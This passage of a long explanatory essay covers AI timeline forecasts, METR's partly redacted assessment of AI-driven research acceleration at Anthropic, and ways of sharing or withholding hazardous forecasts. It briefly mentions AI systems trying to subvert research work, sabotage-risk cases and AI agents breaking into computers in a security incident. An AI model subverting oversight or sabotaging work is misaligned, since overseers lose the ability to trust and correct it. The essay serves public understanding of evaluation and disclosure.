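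Clark made a subtler mistake, though he co-founded Anthropic and follows the research closely. He told his readers that METR had measured how long people can trust AI to work by itself. About nine months after the paper came out, one of its main authors corrected this reading and several others in an article for METR. The horizon measures how much human work AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and AI usually finishes that work much faster than a person would. The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of task. It was 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

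The numbers are also imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next version, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the wide interval to the fact that METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she already thought this was much too low.

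METR's author still stood by the long-run slope of the trend and the projection that AI could do month-long tasks around 2030. Problems arise when people use the slope to predict the date of something else. The AI Futures Project had used METR's graph as its main evidence for when AI could replace programmers. The METR author pointed out that this date could move from 2028 to 2050 depending on one hard-to-measure setting in the project's model, which controls how much easier each doubling becomes than the last.

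Publishing the graph was still probably good for public understanding. Before it, people had many test scores that they couldn't compare. Critics like Second Thoughts could write a useful rebuttal only because METR had described its tasks and admitted their limits, though presumably far fewer people read the corrections than saw the graph.

### Do people need a date?

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks these arguments are a distraction. In April 2025 she wrote that dates make people panic and quibble with the forecast, when in her view the evidence already justifies a pause. She complained that forecasters tend to present a well-researched date and leave their audience to work out what to do. She had seen people abandon promising projects because they might not peak until 2029, or rule out a PhD as if a student could achieve nothing before graduating.

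Such people are treating a median as a deadline. Suppose one project does 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of good in the four years from 2026 to 2029, and a quicker one does 2 units every year. Suppose also that the chance of there still being time to make a difference is 90% in 2026, then 70%, 50% and 40%. The slower project has an expected benefit of

0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.5 units,

against 5 for the quicker one, even though its best year comes after the median.

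But this is an argument for using forecasts better, and several people replied that plans do depend on dates. A campaigner should learn to talk to the current administration if politicians will make the big decisions about AI before January 2029, but Democrats have about an even chance of being in charge if the decisions come later. Dates also affect how fast a philanthropist should spend, whether a student should start a long degree, and whether research on today's models will apply to the dangerous ones. One commenter noted that a campaign for a pause also has to choose when to use its money and staff.

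Clark had made the same point about policy a few weeks earlier. He had been recommending measures that are useful whenever powerful AI arrives, such as independent testing and better monitoring of the economy. He doubted that these would be enough if it arrived in 2026 or 2027. But he thought stronger measures, such as compulsory testing before release or security so strict that it makes a company's staff miserable, would be regrettable if powerful AI arrived much later.

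Suppose a strong measure does *B* of good if AI arrives soon and *C* of harm if it doesn't, and the chance of its arriving soon is *p*. The measure is worthwhile if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If the good would be four times the harm, *p* has to exceed 20%. A forecast that raises a government's estimate from 5% to 35% should therefore change its policy, but a further rise to 65% should not. This supports one commenter's view that the difference between two, five and twenty years matters for decisions, but that much finer distinctions often don't. Elmore is probably right that her colleagues spend too much time on the finer distinctions.

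Her critics had a better point about the audience. People who have followed AI for years may have nothing to learn from another forecast, but most officials and newcomers don't know the case for short timelines, or haven't taken it in. One writer said he wrote his articles for those people. Elmore answered that officials will listen when ordinary voters are worried, and that dates are a poor way to persuade either group. Vance's interest in *AI 2027* suggests that a story with dates can reach an official directly, but what he seems to have taken from it suggests she was right to want a clear request attached. She exempted *AI 2027* from most of her criticism.

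In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors insisted that their scenario, *AI 2027*, was not a recommendation. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, ban runaway intelligence explosions, and delay superintelligence until 2040. They use the time to solve alignment and to spread the technology's power among more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies would have to show outsiders "everything but the model weights". He admitted that the audience probably wouldn't listen, but thought it was still worth saying what would be good.

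### Warning too early

In 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives were signing statements about extinction, one member of the AI risk community worried that the warnings had been too successful too soon. They thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 people would have seen many benefits from AI and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe, and politicians who had spoken up would look silly. Nobody would want to hear about the danger again just as it became real. Clark calls this risk "Chicken Little".

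Some readers doubted that the public would lose interest, because AI would keep doing impressive and disturbing things. Others replied that useful, apparently harmless AI would make people less willing to believe in the risk. Another argument is that campaigning for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. Critics answer that American presidents who get laws through Congress tend to gain influence rather than use it up, so an early success for the campaign could make a later pause easier.

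By late 2026, the readers who expected AI to stay impressive look right. Even in January 2026, when headlines said AI's doom was postponed, the coverage was about how many years the delay would be. But if the November forecasts fail, the warning will have been much more specific than in 2023, and politicians who relied on it will be able to point to the year it named. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi worries that some people already treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when AI takes longer.

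### If institutions set the pace

Other critics think forecasters are predicting the timing of the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the idea that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, had said something similar about *AI 2027*, telling the Guardian that the enormous inertia of the real world would delay a complete transformation of society.

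A public forecast of AI capabilities could mislead a government about jobs, hospitals or schools if adoption there takes years. For example, a ministry might prepare for mass unemployment in 2028 and find that most employers were still testing AI.

The argument is harder to apply to the danger in *AI 2027*, which starts inside one company. An AI system that takes over its own development doesn't have to wait for hospitals to buy it, so the relevant date for that risk would be when AI gains the capability. And if institutions do change slowly, they need to hear about the danger earlier. A parliament that takes four years to set up a competent regulator would have to begin in 2026 to be ready for AI that arrives in 2030.

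## Can conclusions be published while the evidence is withheld?

Critics of METR's graph of task lengths could write useful rebuttals because METR had described the tasks behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave them much less to examine. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Everyone else had to decide how far to trust conclusions they couldn't check, and many forecasters trusted them enough to change the dates they had predicted.

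### What METR was allowed to see

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It had test scores for unreleased models, about 15 interviews, and Anthropic's data on algorithmic efficiency (how much computing a given result requires) and forecasts for a future model. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's staff frequently and helped to collect and analyse the data. In a passage thezvi quotes, METR said it believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration.

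METR's access had limits. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics. METR worked from records and conversations and never tried the unreleased models itself. It hadn't asked to, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped outsiders judge whether safety research was keeping up, the concern Dario Amodei gave in September as his reason for wanting the industry to slow down.

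METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### Twice as fast, with wide uncertainty

The main public evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the scores had jumped once and that the pace had not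 lastingly changed.

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The increase was also smaller, at 1.4 times, when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests.

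METR's overall judgement also drew on the hidden evidence. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Progress that would have taken three years at the old pace would take about 28 months at 1.3 times that pace, 18 months at twice and 12 months at three times.

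METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part at the start. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who used the best unreleased model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Setting up more experiments does not necessarily speed up research,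 because staff may still have to wait for computers to run them, or may learn nothing from the results.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within a year, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no significant ones. But it wasn't confident in this result, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders have none of those details, so they have reason to be cautious too.

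All these estimates concern well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower. It may also have been faster than the index suggests, because AI's scores on mathematics tests had not risen much faster even as it began to solve famous open problems.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

Under the terms of the assessment, METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, and Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and whether its findings depended significantly on that information. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. The public version included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, but METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they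 covered.

The withheld evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. The public couldn't try to interpret the evidence, so it had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

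Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, explained further in a statement on the day the report came out, which ETV Bharat reproduced. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he thought revealing the causes of the speedup would be wrong, both for commercial reasons and because it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff and said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

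The safety argument is convincing for some of the material. If METR had shown which stages of training had improved most, a rival would have known where to put its researchers, even without learning any of the methods. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. The argument is weaker for totals, because a single figure for how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving would show competitors how quickly they need to move but very little about how to do it.

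The conclusions that METR did publish also help competitors a little. Competitors now know that a leading company has roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute, and that it probably did so mainly by using AI in its research. One quotation in the public report describes a method: researchers "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Other leading companies presumably work much the same way already, but a company reluctant to spend heavily on AI agents would have a good reason to reconsider.

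It is hard to tell how much the commercial motive mattered, because almost anything that would help a rival go faster is also worth money to Anthropic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Three weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already given commercial sensitivity as a reason for not publishing information about compute and training. Anthropic said it would instead give that information to evaluators and let them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

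METR could have helped by saying which redactions it thought the safety argument justified, but it only reported Anthropic's reason, without endorsing it. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, so its restraint doesn't necessarily mean it agreed.

### The two versions of the August report

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. The comparison matters because of a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is a plausible cause. By then the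 company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It added that this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

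"Not yet" is technically true, because 1.97 is less than 2, but it suggests that the company still had some way to go. A difference of 0.03 means nothing when the real figure could easily be 1.3 or 3. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

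METR published a separate assessment of that August report on the same day as its main findings. METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

This is the best argument for letting an evaluator see evidence that it can't publish. Nobody could have found the difference by reading the public report more carefully, and METR described it without revealing technical details. The case also shows why a company's own summary is a poor substitute. Anthropic's policy required more of the company if the figure was above two, so Anthropic had a reason to prefer a figure below two, whether or not this influenced anyone.

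Anthropic has since changed its public position. At the start of November, it said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications, but not what it would do as a result.

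McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering the speed of its progress, its position on the policy and new safety and security measures. That analysis doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. The filing answers the question about the threshold, but the evidence is still as hard to check as before.

### Why earlier redactions mattered less

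METR had worked with confidential material before without having to ask for so much trust. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it left out some details of a safety checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato said the omissions did not affect its conclusions.

METR also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In an October 2025 pilot, it saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) did the same kind of review for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted report. A reviewer who sees both versions can judge whether the public one fairly represents the private one, and METR gave its view of the redactions in both reviews.

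A May 2026 review shows how much an evaluator can usefully criticise when readers can follow the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

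METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. Outsiders could test the model too. By November, METR was trying to measure how fast a company was working in private, on models that outsiders couldn't use, and there was much less public evidence to make up for the redactions.

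### Changing a forecast on evidence nobody can see

In response, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risk of losing control of AI, said he had been seriously wrong to expect AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report, called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

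The philosopher Toby Ord made the strongest criticism, according to Rodriguez. One of the models in the data, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this, Ord found that Anthropic's progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic hadn't redacted.

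That reply may well be correct, since METR did say that the hidden evidence made it take the estimate of a doubling more seriously. But Ord can't answer it. In an ordinary scientific dispute, he would now examine the main reasons and say whether they were any better. Here, anyone defending the estimate can discount a fault in the public evidence by saying that the estimate rests mainly on evidence critics can't see.

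Even so, it was reasonable to move a forecast somewhat. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that METR is right about a doubling and a 30% chance that Ord's 1.4 is nearer the truth. Progress that would have taken 36 months at the old pace would then take, on average,

0.7 × (36/2) + 0.3 × (36/1.4) = 20.3 months.

On this question, the reader can expect AI sooner without deciding between METR and Ord, because trusting METR completely gives 18 months and trusting Ord completely gives about 26.

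METR's result also had some support from elsewhere. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine whether Anthropic had only been catching up with its rivals. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced. As thezvi points out, Anthropic itself had published estimates of 1.5 times or more in the documents it released with recent models, so METR's figure was not a complete surprise.

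The predictions of superintelligence within a year or two need much more than this figure. They depend on AI being the main cause of the acceleration and on nothing getting in the way, because only then would better AI keep making progress faster. Rodriguez describes how this could go. Anthropic has just made two years of progress in one year. The next two years' worth might take six months, then three months, then six weeks. These periods add up to

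6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months,

so progress would become almost unlimited around October 2027 unless something stopped it. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate instead, the same 12 months would bring only another two years' worth. Something would presumably run out before the first pattern reached its end, but even a few steps of it would be dramatic.

To choose between these futures, a reader has to know why METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI and why it found no bottlenecks, but these parts of the report have the least public evidence. Outsiders can partly check how much faster Anthropic has become, but they mostly have to rely on METR's judgment about whether Anthropic will keep accelerating, and METR is unsure.

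Cotra tried to work out what a doubling would require. Suppose that growing computing power and better algorithms each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If total progress doubles from 1 to 2 while computing power grows as before, the contribution from algorithms has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which is three times as much. She then assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

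rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Tripling the rate of discovery would then take 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra settled on roughly ten, to allow for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. She noted that this was surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls.

The match is less impressive than it sounds, because her calculation starts from METR's conclusion that progress has doubled and so can't confirm it. Her result also depends heavily on the weight the formula gives to labour. With a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the answer would be about 5 instead of 9. She herself called her estimate very uncertain.

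A newspaper reader might also think that several experts had independently reached the same view. Greenblatt, Cotra, Christiano and the AI Futures Project all cited METR's report when they shortened their forecasts or described the new danger. Each had other evidence too, but if METR misread the withheld data, all four share part of that mistake. Their agreement therefore provides much less confirmation than it would if each had examined the data separately.

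Withholding data also leaves sceptics with less evidence to work with. Ramez Naam mostly left Anthropic out of his comparison of AI's performance on real work and on tests, because it hadn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's and Google's. Those two companies' releases suggest that a developer can share some internal measurements, though figures on how well AI does everyday work probably reveal less than an account of which training methods are improving.

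### What critics want instead

Six weeks before METR's report, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that outside investigations should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust the investigators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra also argued that publishing evidence would help companies learn about each other's safety practices, which they mostly do from public documents because it is legally and socially difficult for competitors to share details in private. Outside scientists could also contribute if they had the evidence, and they have less to gain than the companies' own staff from going faster. Published evidence would also make it easier to spot an evaluator that was incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

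She thought METR had come fairly close to this in its August 2026 report on a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. She told readers that if they read it carefully, their interpretation would be about as good as hers. METR said its Anthropic report did not reach the same standard. The subject probably explains much of the difference. An account of how AI agents broke into some computers can help other companies protect themselves, but gives them few ideas for training a better model.

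The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Thezvi agreed and thought legislators should ask for the full METR report, along with everything else the company and Amodei know about the subject. He would have liked fewer redactions, but he accepted them if the alternative was no report.

Unlike publication, a subpoena would let a committee study the evidence in private without giving it to Anthropic's competitors. That would address most of McCandlish's safety argument. It would do less for the public, who would have to trust the committee as well as METR. The committee would need advisers who could interpret data that METR's own team had disagreed about, and a leak would become more likely as more people saw the material. Companies might also become less willing to invite evaluators in, or to write down candid estimates, if Congress could demand the results. But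 a legislature deciding whether to slow down a whole industry has a strong claim to see the evidence, and at present companies decide how much to show.

Anthropic's newer agreement with METR addresses part of the problem. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require "narrowly defined" redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. McCandlish said this arrangement was separate from the work behind the November report.

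The right to object is an improvement, since METR could now say that it thought a redaction protected Anthropic's profits more than anyone's safety. But readers would still not see the evidence, and the design of Anthropic's models remains off limits even to METR. Reuters (via NDTV) also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies still choose their own evaluators, and one that objects too often may not be chosen again.

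## What choices lie between full publication and secrecy, and how can a forecaster choose?

A forecaster can limit what people read, who reads it, and when. She can redact parts of her analysis, as Anthropic did with METR's report, or release only her predicted date. She can also show the analysis to a few colleagues, brief a government, post a draft where mostly specialists will see it, or wait a year before publishing. Even if she publishes everything, she can choose which warnings and policy proposals to include.

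### Private circulation

In 2018, a couple of people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, hosted a confidential talk on AI, according to an attendee's comment on Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025). The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous.

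Keeping quiet reduces that risk, but it distorts the public record. Suppose five forecasters expect AGI in 10 years and five expect it in 40. If only the second group publishes, outsiders will think the experts agree on 40. In a separate forum discussion, another person recalled that people working on existential risk went quiet about timelines, and that confusing hints followed about who was worried and how much.

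Private work is also hard to build on. In their research agenda for the field, *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) noted that significant work on likely paths to transformative AI circulated only through platforms such as Google Docs. A newcomer without the right contacts would have to repeat that work.

The person who described the 2018 talk wished that people would publish hashes of the beliefs they couldn't share. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. Nobody can feasibly recover a long text from its hash, but if the forecaster releases the text later, anyone can run the program and confirm that she had written it by the time she published the hash. She has to add random words to a forecast as short as "AGI in 2027" before hashing it, or a reader could guess it by trying every year. She should also say how many forecasts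 she has hashed, or she could make ten and reveal only the one that came true. A hash would give her a track record without giving a developer any ideas, but it wouldn't help anyone prepare.

### Conjecture's tiers

Once more than a handful of people know something, keeping it private takes rules. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives an unusually detailed example. The company labels every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and they may discuss it only with each other. Private information may circulate within named groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and of another safety organisation. A single infohazard coordinator knows about every secret and private project and settles disputes. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior manager, loses their job.

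Conjecture justifies this with some arithmetic about trust. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is

0.99³⁰ = 74%.

If each of a memo's 30 readers has a 95% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%. At 90% each, it is only 4%. With five readers at 95%, it would be 77%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, and telling a friend is less harmful than telling a competitor. Still, it gives good reason to be sceptical when someone calls a memo with 30 readers confidential.

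The rules make it much easier to keep something secret than to release it. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Publishing private information requires the agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

Requiring everyone's agreement protects against a single overconfident member. Suppose a publication would do harm, and each of five members has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If any member can publish alone, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. If all five have to agree, it is about 1 in 3,000. But the rule also blocks good publications. If releasing the work would do good, and each member has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 67% chance that it stays private. So the rule makes sense only if a harmful release is much worse than a missed opportunity, as Conjecture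 believed was the case for techniques for training AI faster.

The policy's examples of hazards all concern training. They include code, new techniques, and even Conjecture's interest in a technique somebody else has already published. They don't include forecasts, but a forecaster could use the same tiers. She might publish her date, show her model to two or three named research groups, and keep a list of the people who know which technical ideas worry her. One reader complained that the policy has rules for handling a hazardous idea but little guidance on recognising one. A forecaster would have the same problem, since the policy mostly leaves that to the judgement of project leaders and the coordinator.

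### Telling only the government

A forecaster can share an analysis privately with a government, which can then regulate AI companies or fund safety research without making the analysis public. This keeps the analysis from investors and rival developers, but the government could use it to speed up AI. Frisch and Peierls gave their 1940 calculation about uranium only to British officials, and it probably sped up the atomic bomb more than any public warning did.

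In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a modern version for data from AI companies. Companies would report confidentially to governments on how far AI has automated AI research, and governments might publish only industry-wide totals. The reports might cover how companies divide their computing power, how much of their research budget goes to capital instead of staff, how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work.

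Publishing only combined totals would help hide which company is ahead, which matters if a close race tempts companies to neglect safety. But each company can subtract its own figure from the total. If only two companies report, each learns the other's exact figure. With five, each learns only the sum of the other four, and can infer little about any one of them unless one figure is much larger than the rest.

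Two American state laws already require some disclosure from AI developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and the public has no right to see these summaries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires a company to measure or disclose how quickly its research is speeding up, although the subject could come up in a risk assessment. The laws also don't require anything of outside forecasters.

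### Ajeya Cotra's draft

On 18 September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on LessWrong. It used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. Anyone could read the report and put their own assumptions into its model. But Cotra asked people not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter.

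Her two reasons were that the conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and that the report might contain errors. She had written most of it before July and had not fully incorporated the feedback since then. Neither reason was the risk of speeding up AI.

In February 2021, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Ajeya Cotra whether she was reluctant to publish her AI timelines work broadly because it might encourage unsafe capabilities research. She replied that she wasn't convinced this risk outweighed the benefits of helping people know what to expect and of finding out whether her own views were wrong. But some people she had consulted in the AI risk community were more concerned. She respected their judgement, so she posted the draft report on LessWrong and avoided anything that might spread it much more widely. Neither her manager nor Open Philanthropy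 had asked her to do this, and she hadn't mentioned the concern about acceleration in her original post.

At the time she guessed that very few people outside her own community had heard of the report. The report soon became better known. She had already given an interview about it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and in May 2021 she discussed it at length with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), published in Astral Codex Ten, reviewed all 169 pages for a much larger readership. It gave the report's headline figures as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. The LessWrong page, *Draft report on AI timelines*, lists more than a hundred later posts and comments that link to it, the latest from July 2026.

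In February 2023, Max Roser of Our World in Data, a website that explains research to the general public, published an article that charted Cotra's findings. The chart also showed the views of 812 AI experts and the combined estimate of 315 Metaculus forecasters, according to *AI timelines* (Aldred, 2023). The article soon appeared on another large site, the World Economic Forum's, as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023).

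Much of this fit Cotra's request, because a long interview isn't low-bandwidth. The chart was closer to what she had wanted to avoid, though by 2023 she may no longer have minded. She had told Filan that her model's estimates of the computing power required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. A reader who sees her work as one entry on a chart of 1,128 people's forecasts can't learn much about where that uncertainty comes from.

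Cotra was right to worry about errors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls her report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s, but says that its date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. Her main mistake was to expect algorithms to become roughly 30% more efficient each year, when later data showed a rate of about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, effective computing power for training grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. When someone later put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

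Cotra had said in the report that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Because the draft was open, critics could find the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned it almost as an aside, and Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, correctly argued two years later that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. The draft attracted informed criticism, as intended, but many people presumably saw the forecast date without seeing the corrections.

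A date in the 2050s is unlikely to have brought much money into AI. The greater danger was probably complacency. In a 2025 post, Yudkowsky argued that long timelines like Cotra's had effectively controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. One commenter, who had some knowledge of the organisation at the time, agreed that it had roughly 30-year timelines but thought they made little difference to its grants for technical research, because people prefer to act on the possibility that AI will come soon. Both were arguing about the damage done by a wrong forecast, which was much closer to Cotra's stated reasons than to her advisers' concern about acceleration.

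### Only the date, or everything a year later

A date published without technical reasons reveals no training methods, but the main weakness of this approach is that readers can't check the assumptions behind the date. Roser's chart, for example, omits the assumption about algorithms, so readers couldn't have found Cotra's mistake from the chart.

A forecaster can instead publish the full argument after a delay. The updated model came from Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, who added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. According to someone who did much of the engineering, Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021. He spent the next year adding features, responding to feedback and checking that the results were robust. The report was nearly final well before ChatGPT came out, and he published it two months after the release, in January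 2023.

This wasn't an attempt at secrecy, but another commenter could easily imagine a cynic thinking that Open Philanthropy had held back a report about short timelines until the subject became respectable. The commenter defended the organisation by arguing that no large organisation could have changed its strategy, rewritten the report and approved it in two months. A forecaster who delays publication can avoid some of this suspicion by saying at the start that the analysis exists and when she plans to release it.

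Delaying publication works better for technical ideas than for forecast dates. If a developer would have had the same idea within six months, publishing it after six months does no harm. But a warning loses value as the event approaches. A delay of thirteen months was a small part of the two decades that Davidson's model then implied. If a forecaster in December 2026 expects superhuman AI researchers in late 2027, the same delay would use up all the warning time.

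### When people share only the graph

How a forecaster presents her results can matter as much as whom she shows them to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked how AI timelines could be formulated to "maximize benefits and minimize harms". They had invited 32 experts to help set priorities for AI forecasting research, and 15 took part. Ten of them rated the importance of understanding the information hazards of AI forecasts and deciding how to guard or share the data. Their average rating was 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.83 across all the questions.

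The agenda's suggestions are mostly about communication, and it doesn't offer a way to decide what to withhold. Researchers could test how people react to the same forecast in different forms, and whether their beliefs about the presenter's motives matter. They could also learn from how climate and disaster forecasters explain probabilities.

METR gave a practical answer in August 2025, when it described how it had presented a surprising result. Experienced open-source programmers in its experiment worked more slowly when they could use AI tools, although they had expected to work faster. METR's researchers thought the gap between expectation and reality was a more reliable finding than the slowdown. They considered titling the main graph to say that developers overestimate the speedup, which would have played down the slowdown.

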